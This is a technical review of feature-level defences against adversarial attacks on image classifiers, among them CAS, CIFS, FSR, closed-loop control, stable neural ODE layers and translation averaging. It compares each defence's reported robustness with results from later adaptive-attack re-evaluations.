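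The block is an addition to adversarial training. Xie and colleagues put four of them in ResNet-152, a large ImageNet classifier, and trained the whole network on images attacked with 30 steps of PGD at a budget of 16/256. Under a ten-step targeted attack at the same budget, accuracy was 52.5% without the blocks and 55.7% with them. The best earlier result was 27.9%, on a different network. The blocks account for 3.2 points of the 27.8-point improvement over that result. The rest came from larger networks and a better implementation of adversarial training. Even without the blocks, training took about 52 hours on 128 graphics processors.

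A longer attack of 2,000 steps lowered the accuracy to 42.6%. The attack aimed for a random class out of 1,000, which is harder to reach than the most similar wrong class, so an untargeted attack would probably have lowered the accuracy further. A network based on the method also won a 2018 competition with 50.6% accuracy against 48 attackers, but the attackers had no access to its weights.

Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they could not compare the amount of feature noise between networks, because adding a block changes the scale of all the features. The pictures of cleaner feature maps suggest, but don't establish, that the 3.2 points came from removing noise.

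### Reweighting channels by class

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) looked at whole channels instead of positions. In the last hidden layer of an ordinary ResNet-18, attacked images produced stronger activations than clean ones and spread them more evenly over the 512 channels. Attacked images also activated many channels that clean images of the same class rarely activated. Adversarial training removed most of the difference in strength, but attacked images still activated some of the rarely used channels.

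Channel-wise activation suppressing (CAS) tries to reduce the activations of those channels. It averages each channel over its positions and passes the averages to a small linear classifier, which has a weight M_kc for each channel k and class c. CAS then multiplies channel k by M_kc, where c is the correct class during training and the small classifier's predicted class at test time. The training loss is the usual loss plus the small classifier's loss, both computed on adversarial images.

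The module relies on the predicted class, so it can reinforce a wrong prediction. Suppose the small classifier for the 4 × 4 example has weights of 1 and 0.1 for "upright edge", and 0.1 and 1 for "level edge". An image with channel averages of 0.6 and 0.3 scores 0.63 for "upright edge" and 0.36 for "level edge". The module picks the first class and multiplies the averages by that class's weights, giving 0.6 and 0.03, which makes the correct answer clearer. If an attack moves the averages to 0.4 and 0.5, the scores become 0.45 and 0.54. The module now picks the wrong class and changes the averages to 0.04 and 0.5, which widens that class's narrow lead.

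Bai and colleagues reported that CAS consistently improved adversarial training and its variants. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *CIFS*, doubted this and built a related method, channel-wise importance-based feature selection (CIFS). It also works on top of adversarial training, and has three steps:

1. A small probe network predicts the class from the activations of one layer.
2. The method takes the two highest-scoring classes and computes each channel's relevance g_i, the rate at which the sum of the two scores rises when the whole channel rises.
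3. It turns the relevances into multipliers, m_i = exp(g_i) / (exp(g_1) + … + exp(g_n)), and multiplies each channel by its own m_i.

Three channels with relevances of 2, 0 and −1 would get multipliers of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the channel that counts against the likely classes almost disappears.

Using two classes gives CIFS some protection against the probe's mistakes. In an adversarially trained ResNet-18 under PGD, the correct class had the highest score for 46.62% of images and was among the top two for 71.71%. CIFS had a robust accuracy of 51.23% with two classes. This fell to 47.24% with one class, because an attack that fooled the probe then fooled the whole network.

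### An attack that raised accuracy

Yan and colleagues tested both methods with an attack that could target the modules' own predictions as well as the network's final one. It maximised:

(final loss + β · average loss of the modules) / (1 + β)

With β = 0, this is ordinary PGD on the final prediction. Bai and colleagues had also attacked the modules, but always with the β they used in training. Yan and colleagues let the attacker choose β. The table gives accuracies for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under twenty-step PGD at 8/255. The same network with adversarial training alone had an accuracy of 46.62%.

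| What the attack targets | CAS | CIFS |
|---|---|---|
| Final prediction only (β = 0) | 88.45% | 52.64% |
| β = 0.1 | 61.36% | 51.40% |
| β = 2 | 49.76% | 51.23% |
| β = 100 | 47.04% | 51.41% |
| First module only | 45.29% | 54.96% |

With β = 0, CAS was more accurate under attack than on clean images, where its accuracy was 86.73%. This is a very clear sign of gradient masking. The likely cause is the module's choice of class, which selects a column of weights. Backpropagation cannot pass through that choice, and once the module has chosen correctly, its reweighting may make the final prediction so confident that the gradient almost vanishes. An attack on the first module avoids both problems, and under it CAS did slightly worse than adversarial training alone.

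CIFS did much better in this test. Under PGD with 100 steps, it raised robust accuracy from 44.72% to 48.70%. But these figures come from the end of training, when the plain network had overfitted to its training attacks. At their best points during training, the plain network reached 49.47% and CIFS reached 49.76%. In a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, the best results were 54.17% without CIFS and 52.03% with it. Stopping training earlier could therefore achieve most of the gain from CIFS. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean and robust accuracy, CIFS lowered accuracy under the 100-step attack from 48.83% to 43.65%.

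### Repairing fragile features instead of removing them

If Ilyas and colleagues are right that fragile features carry real information about the class, suppressing them throws some of it away. Feature separation and recalibration (FSR), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2023, tries to keep it. A learned mask m, with values between 0 and 1, splits the activations h into a robust part and a fragile part. A small additional network R then adjusts the fragile part before the two are joined again:

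new activations = m · h + R((1 − m) · h)

Unlike the selection in k-WTA, the mask is a smooth approximation to an on/off choice, so gradients can pass through it. FSR is also added to adversarial training. It adds 1.26 million parameters to the 11.17 million of a ResNet-18, so any gain could come partly from the extra capacity. But capacity alone doesn't seem to be enough, because FTA2C, a later method that builds on FSR, adds 10.71 million parameters and had a robust accuracy of 45.42% under AutoAttack in tests by Gonçalves and colleagues, compared with 45.92% for FSR.

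### The same network under stronger attacks

*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares four of these methods with its own defence, which averages features over shifted copies of the image. All the networks are adversarially trained ResNet-18s for CIFAR-10, attacked at 8/255. C&W, named after Carlini and Wagner, compares the score of the correct class with that of the highest-scoring wrong class.

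| Method | Clean images | PGD, 100 steps | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 85.02% | 46.37% | 47.38% | 44.11% |
| With feature denoising | 85.14% | 46.70% | 47.72% | 44.57% |
| With CAS | 85.78% | 49.91% | 53.47% | 44.23% |
| With CIFS | 79.87% | 48.17% | 49.89% | 43.94% |
| With FSR | 81.46% | 51.02% | 49.44% | 46.41% |

CAS gains 6.09 points under C&W and 3.54 under PGD, but only 0.12 under AutoAttack. CIFS gains 2.51 points under C&W and 1.80 under PGD, but loses 0.17 under AutoAttack. A method that made the network more robust should also help against a stronger attack such as AutoAttack. When the gain disappears there, the method has mostly made adversarial examples harder for the weaker attacks to find. Feature denoising shows little sign of this masking, but its gains are small under every attack.

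FSR gains 2.30 points under AutoAttack, about half of its gain under PGD, and loses 3.56 points of accuracy on clean images. Lao and colleagues used FSR's public code and test procedure, so FSR may have had better settings than the other methods. With 10,000 test images, chance alone gives each accuracy a standard error of about half a point, so the other three methods' AutoAttack results are practically indistinguishable from those of adversarial training alone.

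A separate comparison by Gonçalves and colleagues found similar results. Under AutoAttack, their adversarially trained ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 44.28% alone, 43.40% with CAS, 43.65% with CIFS and 45.92% with FSR. They repeated the test with a larger network, two more datasets and two variants of adversarial training, for 18 combinations in all. CAS and CIFS lowered robust accuracy in all 18. FSR raised it in 14, usually by less than a percentage point, and lowered it in four.

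These results conflict with the AutoAttack figures from Yan and colleagues, who measured 44.00% without CIFS and 46.20% with it. The later comparisons are better evidence because Yan and colleagues ran only two of the suite's four attacks, on 2,000 images, and used networks from the end of training, when overfitting had weakened the one without CIFS.

### How much comes from adversarial training?

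Nearly all of the robustness comes from adversarial training. An ordinary ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 0% in the tests by Yan and colleagues, even against twenty-step PGD. In the comparison by Lao and colleagues, adversarial training alone reached 44.11% under AutoAttack, and adding FSR, the best of the four additions, raised this to 46.41%. Adversarial training therefore accounts for about 95% of the final figure, and the neuron mechanism for at most 5%.

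Even that small remainder may not come from the mechanism's effect on attacked images. Training with a module also changes the network's other weights, and those weights might be more robust without the module. Gonçalves and colleagues tested this with their own method, activation amplification and attenuation (A3). A3 learns a scaling factor s between 0 and 1 for each channel and multiplies the channel by 1 − s. During training, it also makes a second version with the channels multiplied by 1 + s, and the loss favours better predictions from the scaled-down version than from the scaled-up one. After training, the researchers switched the scaling off and attacked the network again.

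| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 49.12% | 44.28% |
| Trained with A3, scaling off | 51.56% | 46.72% |
| Trained with A3, scaling on | 58.66% | 47.28% |

Training with A3 raised robust accuracy by 2.44 points under both PGD and AutoAttack, even with the scaling off. Switching the scaling on added 7.10 points under PGD but only 0.56 under AutoAttack. More than four fifths of the gain under AutoAttack therefore came from better weights, and the scaling's large effect under PGD was probably mostly gradient masking. When Gonçalves and colleagues scaled the channels up at test time, which should have helped the attacker, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was still 45.92%, higher than with adversarial training alone.

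Replacing the logarithms in A3's scaling factor with a simple ratio lowered accuracy under twenty-step PGD from 58.66% to 51.95%, but under AutoAttack only from 47.28% to 46.85%. The much larger drop under PGD is further evidence that the choice of formula affects the gradients more than the number of adversarial examples.

Nobody seems to have run the same on/off test for FSR, so its 2.30 points could be split differently. They could also shrink under an attack aimed at FSR's mask. Standard AutoAttack uses the network's final scores and does not target the modules inside, which is where CAS turned out to be weakest. Neither Lao and colleagues nor Gonçalves and colleagues report an attack designed to make the mask treat fragile activations as robust ones.

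## Can shifted activations be moved back to their clean values?

A defender can often move shifted activations back far enough to restore the correct label, but cannot recover the clean values exactly. Most of the benefit tends to disappear once the attacker plans for the correction. Closed-loop control and a stable neural ODE layer both looked effective until other researchers tried better attacks. Averaging features over slightly shifted copies of the image has held up best so far, but it has not yet been put through the most demanding test.

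### Why the clean values are ambiguous

The defender sees only the shifted activations a. As in the three-feature example, these could have come from two different clean images, x₁ and x₂. A correction R turns a into the same result in both cases, so for at least one of the images it must miss the clean activations by half the distance between them or more:

larger of ‖R(a) − h(x₁)‖ and ‖R(a) − h(x₂)‖ ≥ ½ ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖

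Training R on more data or making it larger would not change this. If the two images belong to different classes and the later layers receive only R(a), the network must also misclassify at least one of them.

To move shifted activations back to their clean values, the defender has to assume something about what attacks do or what clean activations look like. For example, the version of NIP that edits activations assumes that a correction stored for one image will also work for another. An attacker who knows the assumption can look for perturbations that violate it.

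### Regenerating features after a universal perturbation

The problem is easier when the attacker must use the same perturbation for every image, because the defender can learn its effects in advance. Borkar, Heide and Karam (2019), in *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration*, designed a defence for this case. They ranked the filters in each layer by the sum of their absolute weights, which limits how far a perturbation can move a filter's output:

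change in output ≤ (sum of absolute weights) × (largest change in input)

A test of the filter ranking removed the attack's effect from the top half of the filters in the first layer and left the rest shifted. The accuracy of CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier, rose from 10% to 56%, compared with 58% on clean images. GoogLeNet and VGG16 also recovered to within two percentage points of their clean accuracy. But the test relied on knowing exactly what the attack had done to each filter, which a real defender doesn't know.

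The defence itself uses feature regeneration units, small networks of four convolutional layers with a shortcut around them. Each unit takes the activations of the top half of the filters in one layer and replaces them with new ones. Borkar and colleagues added at most six units to a network and left its original weights alone. A unit D should satisfy two conditions:

D(shifted activations) ≈ clean activations

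D(clean activations) ≈ clean activations

The units train on a mix of clean and attacked images with the ordinary classification loss, so they learn to produce activations that lead to the correct label. Despite the ≈ sign, those activations need not resemble the clean ones.

Because universal perturbations are slow to compute, the researchers computed only 25 and blended them at random to make 2,000 synthetic ones for training. At an ℓ∞ budget of 10/255, ResNet-152 classified 27.0% of attacked ImageNet images correctly without a defence and 76.1% with the units, compared with 79% of clean images. The units also restored most of the accuracy lost to several kinds of universal attack not used in training.

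Borkar and colleagues then let the attacker compute a new universal perturbation through the units, which had been trained on such perturbations. ResNet-152 still had an accuracy of 73.1%, which is a good result, but against a weak kind of attack. HGD kept 68.9% in the same test, yet PGD with a separate perturbation for each image reduces its accuracy to 0% at less than half the budget. The units' result therefore gives little reason to expect robustness to ordinary PGD.

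### Borrowing statistics from a similar image

The whitening and colouring method of Asadi and colleagues keeps the pattern of the attacked image's activations, but gives them the channel averages, spreads and correlations of a clean reference image. It does not assume a particular perturbation.

At the chosen layer, each position in the feature map supplies one list of channel activations, h. Let m be the average of these lists and Σ their covariance matrix. Splitting Σ into ΦΛΦᵀ gives the directions in which the channels vary independently (the columns of Φ) and the variance along each direction (the diagonal of Λ). With r marking the same quantities for the reference image, the two steps are:

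whitened = Φ Λ^(−1/2) Φᵀ (h − m)

corrected = Φ_r Λ_r^(1/2) Φ_rᵀ (whitened) + m_r

With a single channel, this correction only changes the scale and the average. If the attacked activations are 2, 4 and 6, and the reference has half the spread and an average of 1, the corrected activations are 0, 1 and 2.

The best reference would be the clean version of the same image, which the defender doesn't have. Asadi and colleagues instead searched 200 training images per class for the one with the most similar pixels. Under PGD with a budget of 0.3, correcting layer 13 of VGG16 raised accuracy from 4.76% to 90.61% on MNIST and from 2.57% to 84.22% on Fashion-MNIST. They also compared different reference images:

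| Reference image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean version of the attacked image | 94.27% |
| Training image with the closest pixels | 91.36% |
| Training image from the correct class | 90.54% |
| Training image with the closest activations at layer 7 | 37.11% |
| Training image with the closest activations at layer 10 | 21.14% |
| Training image with the closest activations at layer 13 | 19.64% |

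Even with the clean image's own statistics, accuracy was about five points below the 99.52% the network reached without an attack, because averages and correlations do not determine every activation. The low figures at the bottom come from layers where the closest training image usually belongs to the wrong class. Much of the success may therefore depend on finding an image of the right class by comparing pixels, which is fairly easy with handwritten digits but much harder with photographs.

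Asadi and colleagues argue that the method resists attackers with full access to the model because full whitening is hard to differentiate. That difficulty is a reason to suspect gradient masking. An attacker could apply BPDA by computing the averages and matrices in the forward pass and treating them as constants in the backward pass, which makes the correction a linear function of h with a simple gradient.

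### Steering activations towards a clean manifold

Closed-loop control also needs no reference image. In *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Close-loop Control*, Chen, Li and Zhang (2021), a different team from the one behind NIP, treat the layers of a network as successive moments in a process that a controller can steer. A controller normally compares the current state with a desired one, but here the desired state would be the clean activations, which are unknown. They instead assume that clean activations lie close to a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the layer has neurons, and that attacks mostly push activations off it.

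To find the manifold, the defender passes 5,000 clean training images through the network and records the activations at several layers. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the directions in which the activations vary most. For each layer t, the defender keeps the first r directions as the columns of a matrix V_t. The projection P_t = V_t V_tᵀ keeps the part of the activations that lies along these directions and removes the rest. For a curved manifold, small autoencoders can replace PCA.

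When an image arrives, the defence adds an offset u_t to the activations at each controlled layer. A follow-up, *Self-Healing Robust Neural Networks via Closed-Loop Control* (2022), writes the rule as:

h_(t+1) = F_t(h_t + u_t)

Here F_t is the next part of the network. In a simple form, the defence looks for the offsets that minimise:

J = sum over t of [ ‖(h_t + u_t) − P_t(h_t + u_t)‖² + c ‖u_t‖² ]

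The first term measures the distance from the manifold, and the second discourages large offsets. J doesn't include the label, because the defender does not know it. For each image, the defence proceeds as follows:

1. It sets all the offsets to zero, runs the image through the network and adds up J.
2. It backpropagates J to find how each offset affects the total.
3. It changes all the offsets slightly to lower J, then repeats the forward and backward passes.
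4. After a fixed number of rounds, it runs the network with the final offsets and takes the class with the highest score.

Chen, Li and Zhang tried between 5 and 50 rounds and reported the number that worked best. Optimising the layers together matters because an offset in one layer changes all the later ones. Accuracy under PGD at 2/255 was 4% when they projected each layer separately and 50% when they optimised the layers jointly.

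### What the projection cannot remove

Suppose a layer has two neurons whose activations are always equal for clean images, so the manifold is a line. An attack moves the clean activations (0.6, 0.6) to (0.7, 0.3). With c = 0, the best offset is (−0.2, 0.2), which moves them to (0.5, 0.5). They are back on the line, but each activation is still 0.1 too low. The defence cannot correct this error, because (0.5, 0.5) is also a normal pair of clean activations.

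Chen, Li and Zhang prove a general version of this for a simplified network with linear layers. If the layers also preserve lengths, the error that remains after t layers is:

‖error‖² = α^(2t) ‖z⊥‖² + ‖z∥‖², with α = c/(1 + c)

The perturbation has a part z⊥ that points off the manifold and a part z∥ that runs along it. With c = 0.25, α is 0.2, so two layers shrink z⊥ to 4% of its length, but z∥ keeps its full length however many layers there are. A manifold with fewer dimensions would leave fewer directions for z∥, but would also erase more detail from clean images.

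On CIFAR-10, control with PCA lowered the clean accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-20 from 92% to 88%. Under PGD, it raised accuracy from 0% to 50% at a budget of 2/255, to 31% at 4/255 and to 11% at 8/255. Under the C&W attack, accuracy with control was 75%, 75% and 76% at the same budgets. Since accuracy did not fall as the budget grew, the C&W test probably used images that the base model only just misclassified.

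### Closed-loop control under an adaptive attack

Croce and colleagues re-tested the defence at 2/255, the perturbation budget where it had done best. No trained model was available, so they had to train their own ResNet-20 and search for settings that were missing from both the paper and the code. Their version had 89.1% accuracy on clean images.

| Attack on the defended network at 2/255 | Accuracy |
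|---|---|
| PGD against the base model, as originally reported | 50% |
| PGD against the base model, reproduced | 34.5% |
| PGD with BPDA against the defended network | 9.5% |
| APGD with BPDA against the defended network | 5.6% |

The reproduction did not match the original 50%, so some of that robustness may have depended on settings the researchers could not recover. But the fall from 34.5% to 5.6% happened on the same network. The base model's accuracy was 0%, so the defence may add a little robustness, but it made classification take 59 times as long.

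Chen, Li and Zhang had argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible in practice. They reasoned that a successful perturbation would need zero distance from the manifold at every layer, so that the defence had nothing to correct. They added that gradient-based attacks could not guarantee this, and that an exhaustive search backwards through the layers would take an extremely large amount of computation.

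But an attack succeeds whenever the label is wrong after the correction, even if the offsets are not zero. In the two-neuron example, the defence detects the perturbation and applies a large offset, but part of the error remains and may be enough to change the label.

The attacker does not need exact gradients through the optimisation either. Croce and colleagues ran the defence on the current image to get the final offsets, then treated them as constants while computing the gradient:

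∇ₓ L ≈ gradient of the loss through the network with u_t fixed at its final values

The attacker then takes a step and runs the defence again to get new offsets. The approximation ignores how the offsets change with the image, but it was good enough to break the defence.

Chen, Li and Zhang tested an attack that keeps the perturbed input on the manifold of input images, and control raised accuracy under it from 1% to 78% at 8/255. But the attack still moved activations in the hidden layers off the manifold, so the defence could correct them. An attack on the whole defended system would have to account for those layers too.

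### Pulling features towards stable points

Closed-loop control runs an optimisation for each image. Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, instead train a layer that should correct features as they pass through it. A neural ordinary differential equation (ODE) layer starts from the features z(0) and moves them continuously for a time T:

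dz/dt = f(z)

The function f is a small trained network. Features stop moving at an equilibrium, where f(z) = 0. An equilibrium is stable if features that start nearby move towards it. For example, if there is a single feature and f(z) = −(z − 0.6), its distance from 0.6 is multiplied by e^(−T) after time T. If an attack lowers the feature from 0.6 to 0.4, the layer returns it to 0.599 by T = 5.

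A useful layer needs stable points for different classes. Suppose they lie at 0 and 1, with a boundary at 0.5. If an attack lowers a clean feature from 0.9 to 0.7, the layer moves it to 1 rather than back to 0.9, but the label stays correct. If the attack lowers it to 0.45, the layer moves it to 0, even further from its clean value and into the wrong class.

For several features, an equilibrium is stable if all the eigenvalues of f's Jacobian have negative real parts. Checking eigenvalues during training would be slow, so Kang and colleagues add three simpler penalties to the loss:

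- f(z(0)) should be close to zero, so that clean features start near an equilibrium.
- Each diagonal entry of the Jacobian should be negative.
- Each diagonal entry should be larger in size than all the other entries in its row combined.

The last two conditions together guarantee stability. The researchers also fix the final layer's weights so that the directions for different classes are as far apart as possible.

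They prove that these conditions can't hold perfectly everywhere. If clean features fill a continuous region, no continuous f can make almost every point in it a stable equilibrium. A stable point attracts nearby features, so those features cannot also stay still. The layer must therefore move some clean features to correct shifted ones.

### A gain that came from gradient masking

Kang and colleagues attached the layer to a frozen network trained with TRADES. They reported that accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack rose from 53.69% to 57.76% at 8/255, and from 59.42% to 67.75% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

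Their results show signs of gradient masking. At 8/255, the defended network was 70.90% accurate under APGD with cross-entropy but only 62.21% accurate under the gradient-free Square Attack. In another test, PGD examples made with a separate ResNet-18 reduced accuracy to 34%, while PGD aimed directly at the defended network reduced it only to 55.59%. The researchers suggested masking as a possible reason.

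The effect of the integration time T is even more suspicious. On CIFAR-100, with a network trained without adversarial training, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 4.33% at T = 6 to 78.80% at T = 8, while accuracy under the Square Attack barely changed, from 87.20% to 86.33%. A larger T gives the layer more time to correct the features, as the theory predicts, but it also shrinks the gradients. In the one-feature example, e^(−T) multiplies both the attack's shift and the gradient the attacker needs.

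Croce and colleagues used this defended model in the transfer test mentioned earlier, computing the perturbations on the TRADES network alone. Its robust accuracy on 1,000 images was 52.2%, below the base model's 53.9%. At the ℓ2 budget, the defended model scored 58.2% and the base model 59.1%. A larger defended model had a robust accuracy of 64.20%, below both the claimed 71.28% and its base model's 66.56%.

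Differences of one or two points on 1,000 images could be due to chance, so the layer may not do harm. But the attacker in the transfer tests did not use the ODE layer, so an attack designed around it could lower accuracy further.

### Averaging features over small translations

Instead of working out where the clean features were, Lao and colleagues try to make the attack's effects cancel. They shift the image by a few pixels in every direction, compute the features of each copy, and shift the resulting feature maps back into line. Then they average them:

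averaged features = (1/N) [A₁φ(g₁x) + … + A_Nφ(g_Nx)]

Here g_i shifts the image, φ computes the features and A_i undoes the shift in the feature map. Translations of up to three pixels in each direction give 49 copies, including the original. The method needs no training, and the rest of the network runs only once, on the averaged features.

The attacker's perturbation shifts along with the image, so it meets the network's pixel grid differently in each copy. If J_i is the Jacobian at copy i, the perturbation changes the aligned features of that copy by approximately:

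v_i ≈ A_i J_i (g_i δ)

The change in the averaged features is the average of the v_i. Its mean squared length over many images is:

mean of ‖(v₁ + … + v_N)/N‖² = (1/N²) [ sum of mean ‖v_i‖² + sum over i ≠ j of mean v_i · v_j ]

If the changes in different copies are uncorrelated, the second sum is zero. If each change also has typical length s, the first sum is Ns², and dividing by N² leaves s²/N. The typical length of the averaged change is therefore s/√N, or one seventh of s with 49 copies.

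The changes are not uncorrelated, however. Lao and colleagues measured average correlations between 0.09 and 0.41 in the layers of a vision transformer, under an attack that accounted for all the translations. They take this as support for the assumption because the values are far from 1. But if all pairs have the same correlation ρ, the typical length becomes:

s √(1/N + (1 − 1/N) ρ)

With 49 copies, the length is 0.33s for a correlation of 0.09 and 0.65s for 0.41, compared with 0.14s for zero correlation. Extra copies would hardly help, because the length can't fall below s√ρ. The derivation also describes an average over images and perturbations, but an attacker who knows the translations can look for a perturbation that pushes the features of all the copies in the same direction.

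The method also needs clean features to agree after alignment, or averaging would blur them. In the main test, clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 85.02% to 84.93%. Robustness also depends on where the features are averaged. On an ordinary ResNet-50 for ImageNet, averaging after the second group of layers gave 24.88% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, compared with 21.76% after the third. Lao and colleagues suggest that deeper features follow the image's movement less closely, but they measured better agreement after the third group than after the second.

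The main test used the adversarially trained ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. The attack ensemble consisted of FGSM, 20-step PGD, 100-step PGD, and C&W, and an image counted as correct only if the model classified it correctly under all four attacks.

| Attack at 8/255 | Adversarial training alone | With averaging, attacker unaware | With averaging, attacker knows every translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps | 46.37% | 55.17% | 52.39% |
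| C&W | 47.38% | 55.53% | 52.73% |
| Attack ensemble | 45.90% | 53.68% | 50.95% |
| AutoAttack | 44.11% | 49.78% | not given |

When the attacker knew the translations, the defence's gain against the ensemble fell by about a third, to 5.05 points. That is still better than closed-loop control or the ODE layer did under an adaptive attack, but the gains from CAS and CIFS disappeared under AutoAttack. If knowing the translations lowered accuracy as much under AutoAttack as it did under the ensemble, the defence's accuracy would be about 47%, three points above adversarial training alone.

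Lao and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks are impractical on standard hardware, because the memory needed for one ImageNet picture on a ResNet-50 rose from 346 MB to 10.6 GB. But many graphics cards have that much memory, and an attacker could backpropagate through the copies one at a time and add up the gradients. On CIFAR-10, the adaptive PGD attack took only eight times as long as the ordinary one. The averaging is differentiable and uses the same translations every time, so AutoAttack could run on the whole defended network without BPDA or EoT.

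## Can a model's own gradients cancel a perturbation in the input?

A model's own gradients can cancel many perturbations if the attacker did not plan for the defence, but there is no good evidence that they help against an attacker who did. Croce and colleagues tested four such methods (anti-adversaries, hedge defence, reversal by natural supervision and AID-Purifier), and none made an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network more robust.

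All four methods change the pixels and leave the activations to follow. So does NIP, but NIP picks a stored perturbation, whereas these methods compute a new one for each image by backpropagation. An attacker raises the loss for the correct label, so the defender would like to lower it again. Because the defender doesn't know the correct label, the methods minimise some other quantity S:

find a small r that minimises S(x + r), then classify x + r

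Here x is the incoming image, attacked or not. The methods differ mainly in their choice of S.

### Anti-adversaries: more confidence in the same label

The simplest choice is to trust the model's first answer. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, take the label ŷ(x) that the model gives to the incoming image and minimise the loss for that label:

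S(x + r) = L(f(x + r), ŷ(x))

The defence uses only the model's output as its signal. It starts from r = 0 and takes two steps, each moving every colour value by 0.15 in the direction that lowers the loss. The total change can reach 0.3, far more than the attacker's 8/255.

This does not move the decision boundary. Suppose the model gives an unattacked picture of a dog a probability of 0.55 for "dog" and 0.45 for "cat". The defence raises "dog" to, say, 0.98. If an attack first changes the probabilities to 0.48 and 0.52, the defence raises "cat" instead. In both cases the defence leaves the model's label unchanged. A large step can occasionally overshoot and change the label, but Croce and colleagues found this to be rare, and it disappeared with smaller steps. Apart from those cases, the defended model has the same adversarial examples as the base model.

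The defence makes adversarial examples harder to find for attacks that rely on scores or gradients. If a small perturbation lowers the base model's confidence from 0.70 to 0.65, the attacker can tell that it helped. With the defence, the same perturbation might lower confidence only from 0.9990 to 0.9989, which is harder to detect. Alfarra and colleagues reported that accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 60.53% to 79.21% on a strong adversarially trained network. On an ordinary ResNet18, accuracy under NES, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's scores, rose from 4.8% to 72.7%.

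The paper acknowledges that any perturbation that fools the base model also fools the defended one. It describes the base model's robust accuracy as a lower bound for the defended model, but its argument also makes it an upper bound. It defends the method by arguing that commercial services usually hide their gradients, so query attacks are more realistic. It also proves that SimBA, a simple query attack, needs more queries against the defended model or fails completely. But the proof assumes that the defence makes its correction along the same direction the attacker is testing. The defence does not hinder an attacker who uses only the predicted labels, and a service could stop score-based attacks just as well by not returning scores.

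### Hedge defence: raising the loss for every class

Hedge defence does not commit to the first answer. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, raise the sum of the losses for all C classes, which in the notation above means minimising:

S(x + r) = −[L(f(x + r), 1) + … + L(f(x + r), C)]

This defence also uses only the model's outputs. It starts from a random point within 8/255 of the incoming image and takes 20 steps of 4/255. The sum of losses is lowest when all classes are equally likely, so the defence moves the image towards a more confident prediction, though not necessarily of the class the model first predicted.

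Wu and colleagues expect the correct class to end up with the highest score because adversarial training makes its score less sensitive to small input changes than the scores of wrong classes. In their example, the image is a single number x. The correct class's score rises by 1 for each unit of x, while the wrong class's score falls by 4. An attack lowers x from 1.2 to 0.2, past a decision boundary at 0.3. The defender then attacks both classes by changing x to lower the sum of their scores. The wrong class's score has the steeper slope, so the sum falls when x rises, and the defence pushes x back towards 1.2.

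However, the example attacks the raw scores, whereas the method attacks the cross-entropy losses, which depend on probabilities. If the correct class has probability p and there are only two classes, the sum of the losses is:

−log p − log(1 − p)

This sum is lowest at p = 0.5 and rises in both directions. At x = 0.2, the wrong class is ahead and p is about 0.38, so raising the sum lowers p further and pushes x away from 1.2. With two classes, hedge defence therefore does the same as an anti-adversary, unless its random start or a large step carries the image across the boundary.

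With more classes, the result is less clear. In a model with C classes, the sum rises with the score of every class whose probability p is above 1/C, at a rate of Cp − 1. If a ten-class model gives a wrong class a probability of 0.5 and the correct class 0.4, the rates are 4 and 3. The defence raises both scores, and the correct class may overtake the wrong one if its score responds more strongly to the pixels.

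When attacks did not take the defence into account, hedge defence did better than random noise on adversarially trained networks. For a network trained with TRADES, accuracy under AutoAttack was 53.09% without a defence, 54.51% with noise and 61.28% with hedge defence. On an ordinary network the two worked equally well, but their effect depended almost entirely on the attack. Both left accuracy at 0% under PGD but raised it from 0.04% to about 84% under FAB. Wu and colleagues attribute the gain under FAB to its images lying very close to the decision boundary. The high success rates of NIP may have a similar cause.

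### Objectives that read hidden activations

Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, take their signal from the layer before the final scores. A small extra network, trained on clean images, turns that layer's activations into a feature list z. It learns to give similar lists to altered copies of the same image, such as crops and recoloured versions, and different lists to other images. For copies i and j of the incoming image, the defence minimises the average of:

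−log [ exp(cos(z_i, z_j)/τ) / sum over k of exp(cos(z_i, z_k)/τ) ]

The sum over k includes the other images, cos measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, and τ is 0.2. If two copies have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to a single other image, the loss is 0.02. If an attack changes these similarities to 0.5 and 0.4, the loss rises to 0.47. Mao and colleagues found that attacks on the label usually raise this loss as a side effect. They call the signal "natural supervision" because it needs no labels. The defence takes 40 steps to lower the loss and can change each colour value by up to twice as much as the attacker can.

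The method could restore an image's correct label without restoring its hidden features. Among images that returned to the correct class, the average distance from the clean activations fell by only about 10%.

AID-Purifier reads two hidden layers, one early and one late. Hwang, Lee and Rhee (2021), in *AID-Purifier*, average each channel over its positions and train a small network D to estimate how adversarial the image is:

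S(x + r) = D(h_low(x + r), h_high(x + r))

The researchers expect the relation between the two layers to differ under attack because the feature shift grows with depth. If D learned only from full-strength attacks, it might give no useful direction once the defence had removed part of the perturbation. They therefore also train it on weakened perturbations. For a random u between 0 and 1, D should output 1 − u for the image:

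x + (1 − u) · γδ

Here x is a clean training image, δ is a PGD perturbation and γ is a scaling factor. Hwang and colleagues reported that the purifier raised an adversarially trained network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 51.64% to 52.65%. An ordinary network with the purifier reached only 1.35%.

Both teams tried to attack their defences. Mao and colleagues had the attacker maximise:

L(f(x + δ), y) − λ · (contrastive loss of x + δ)

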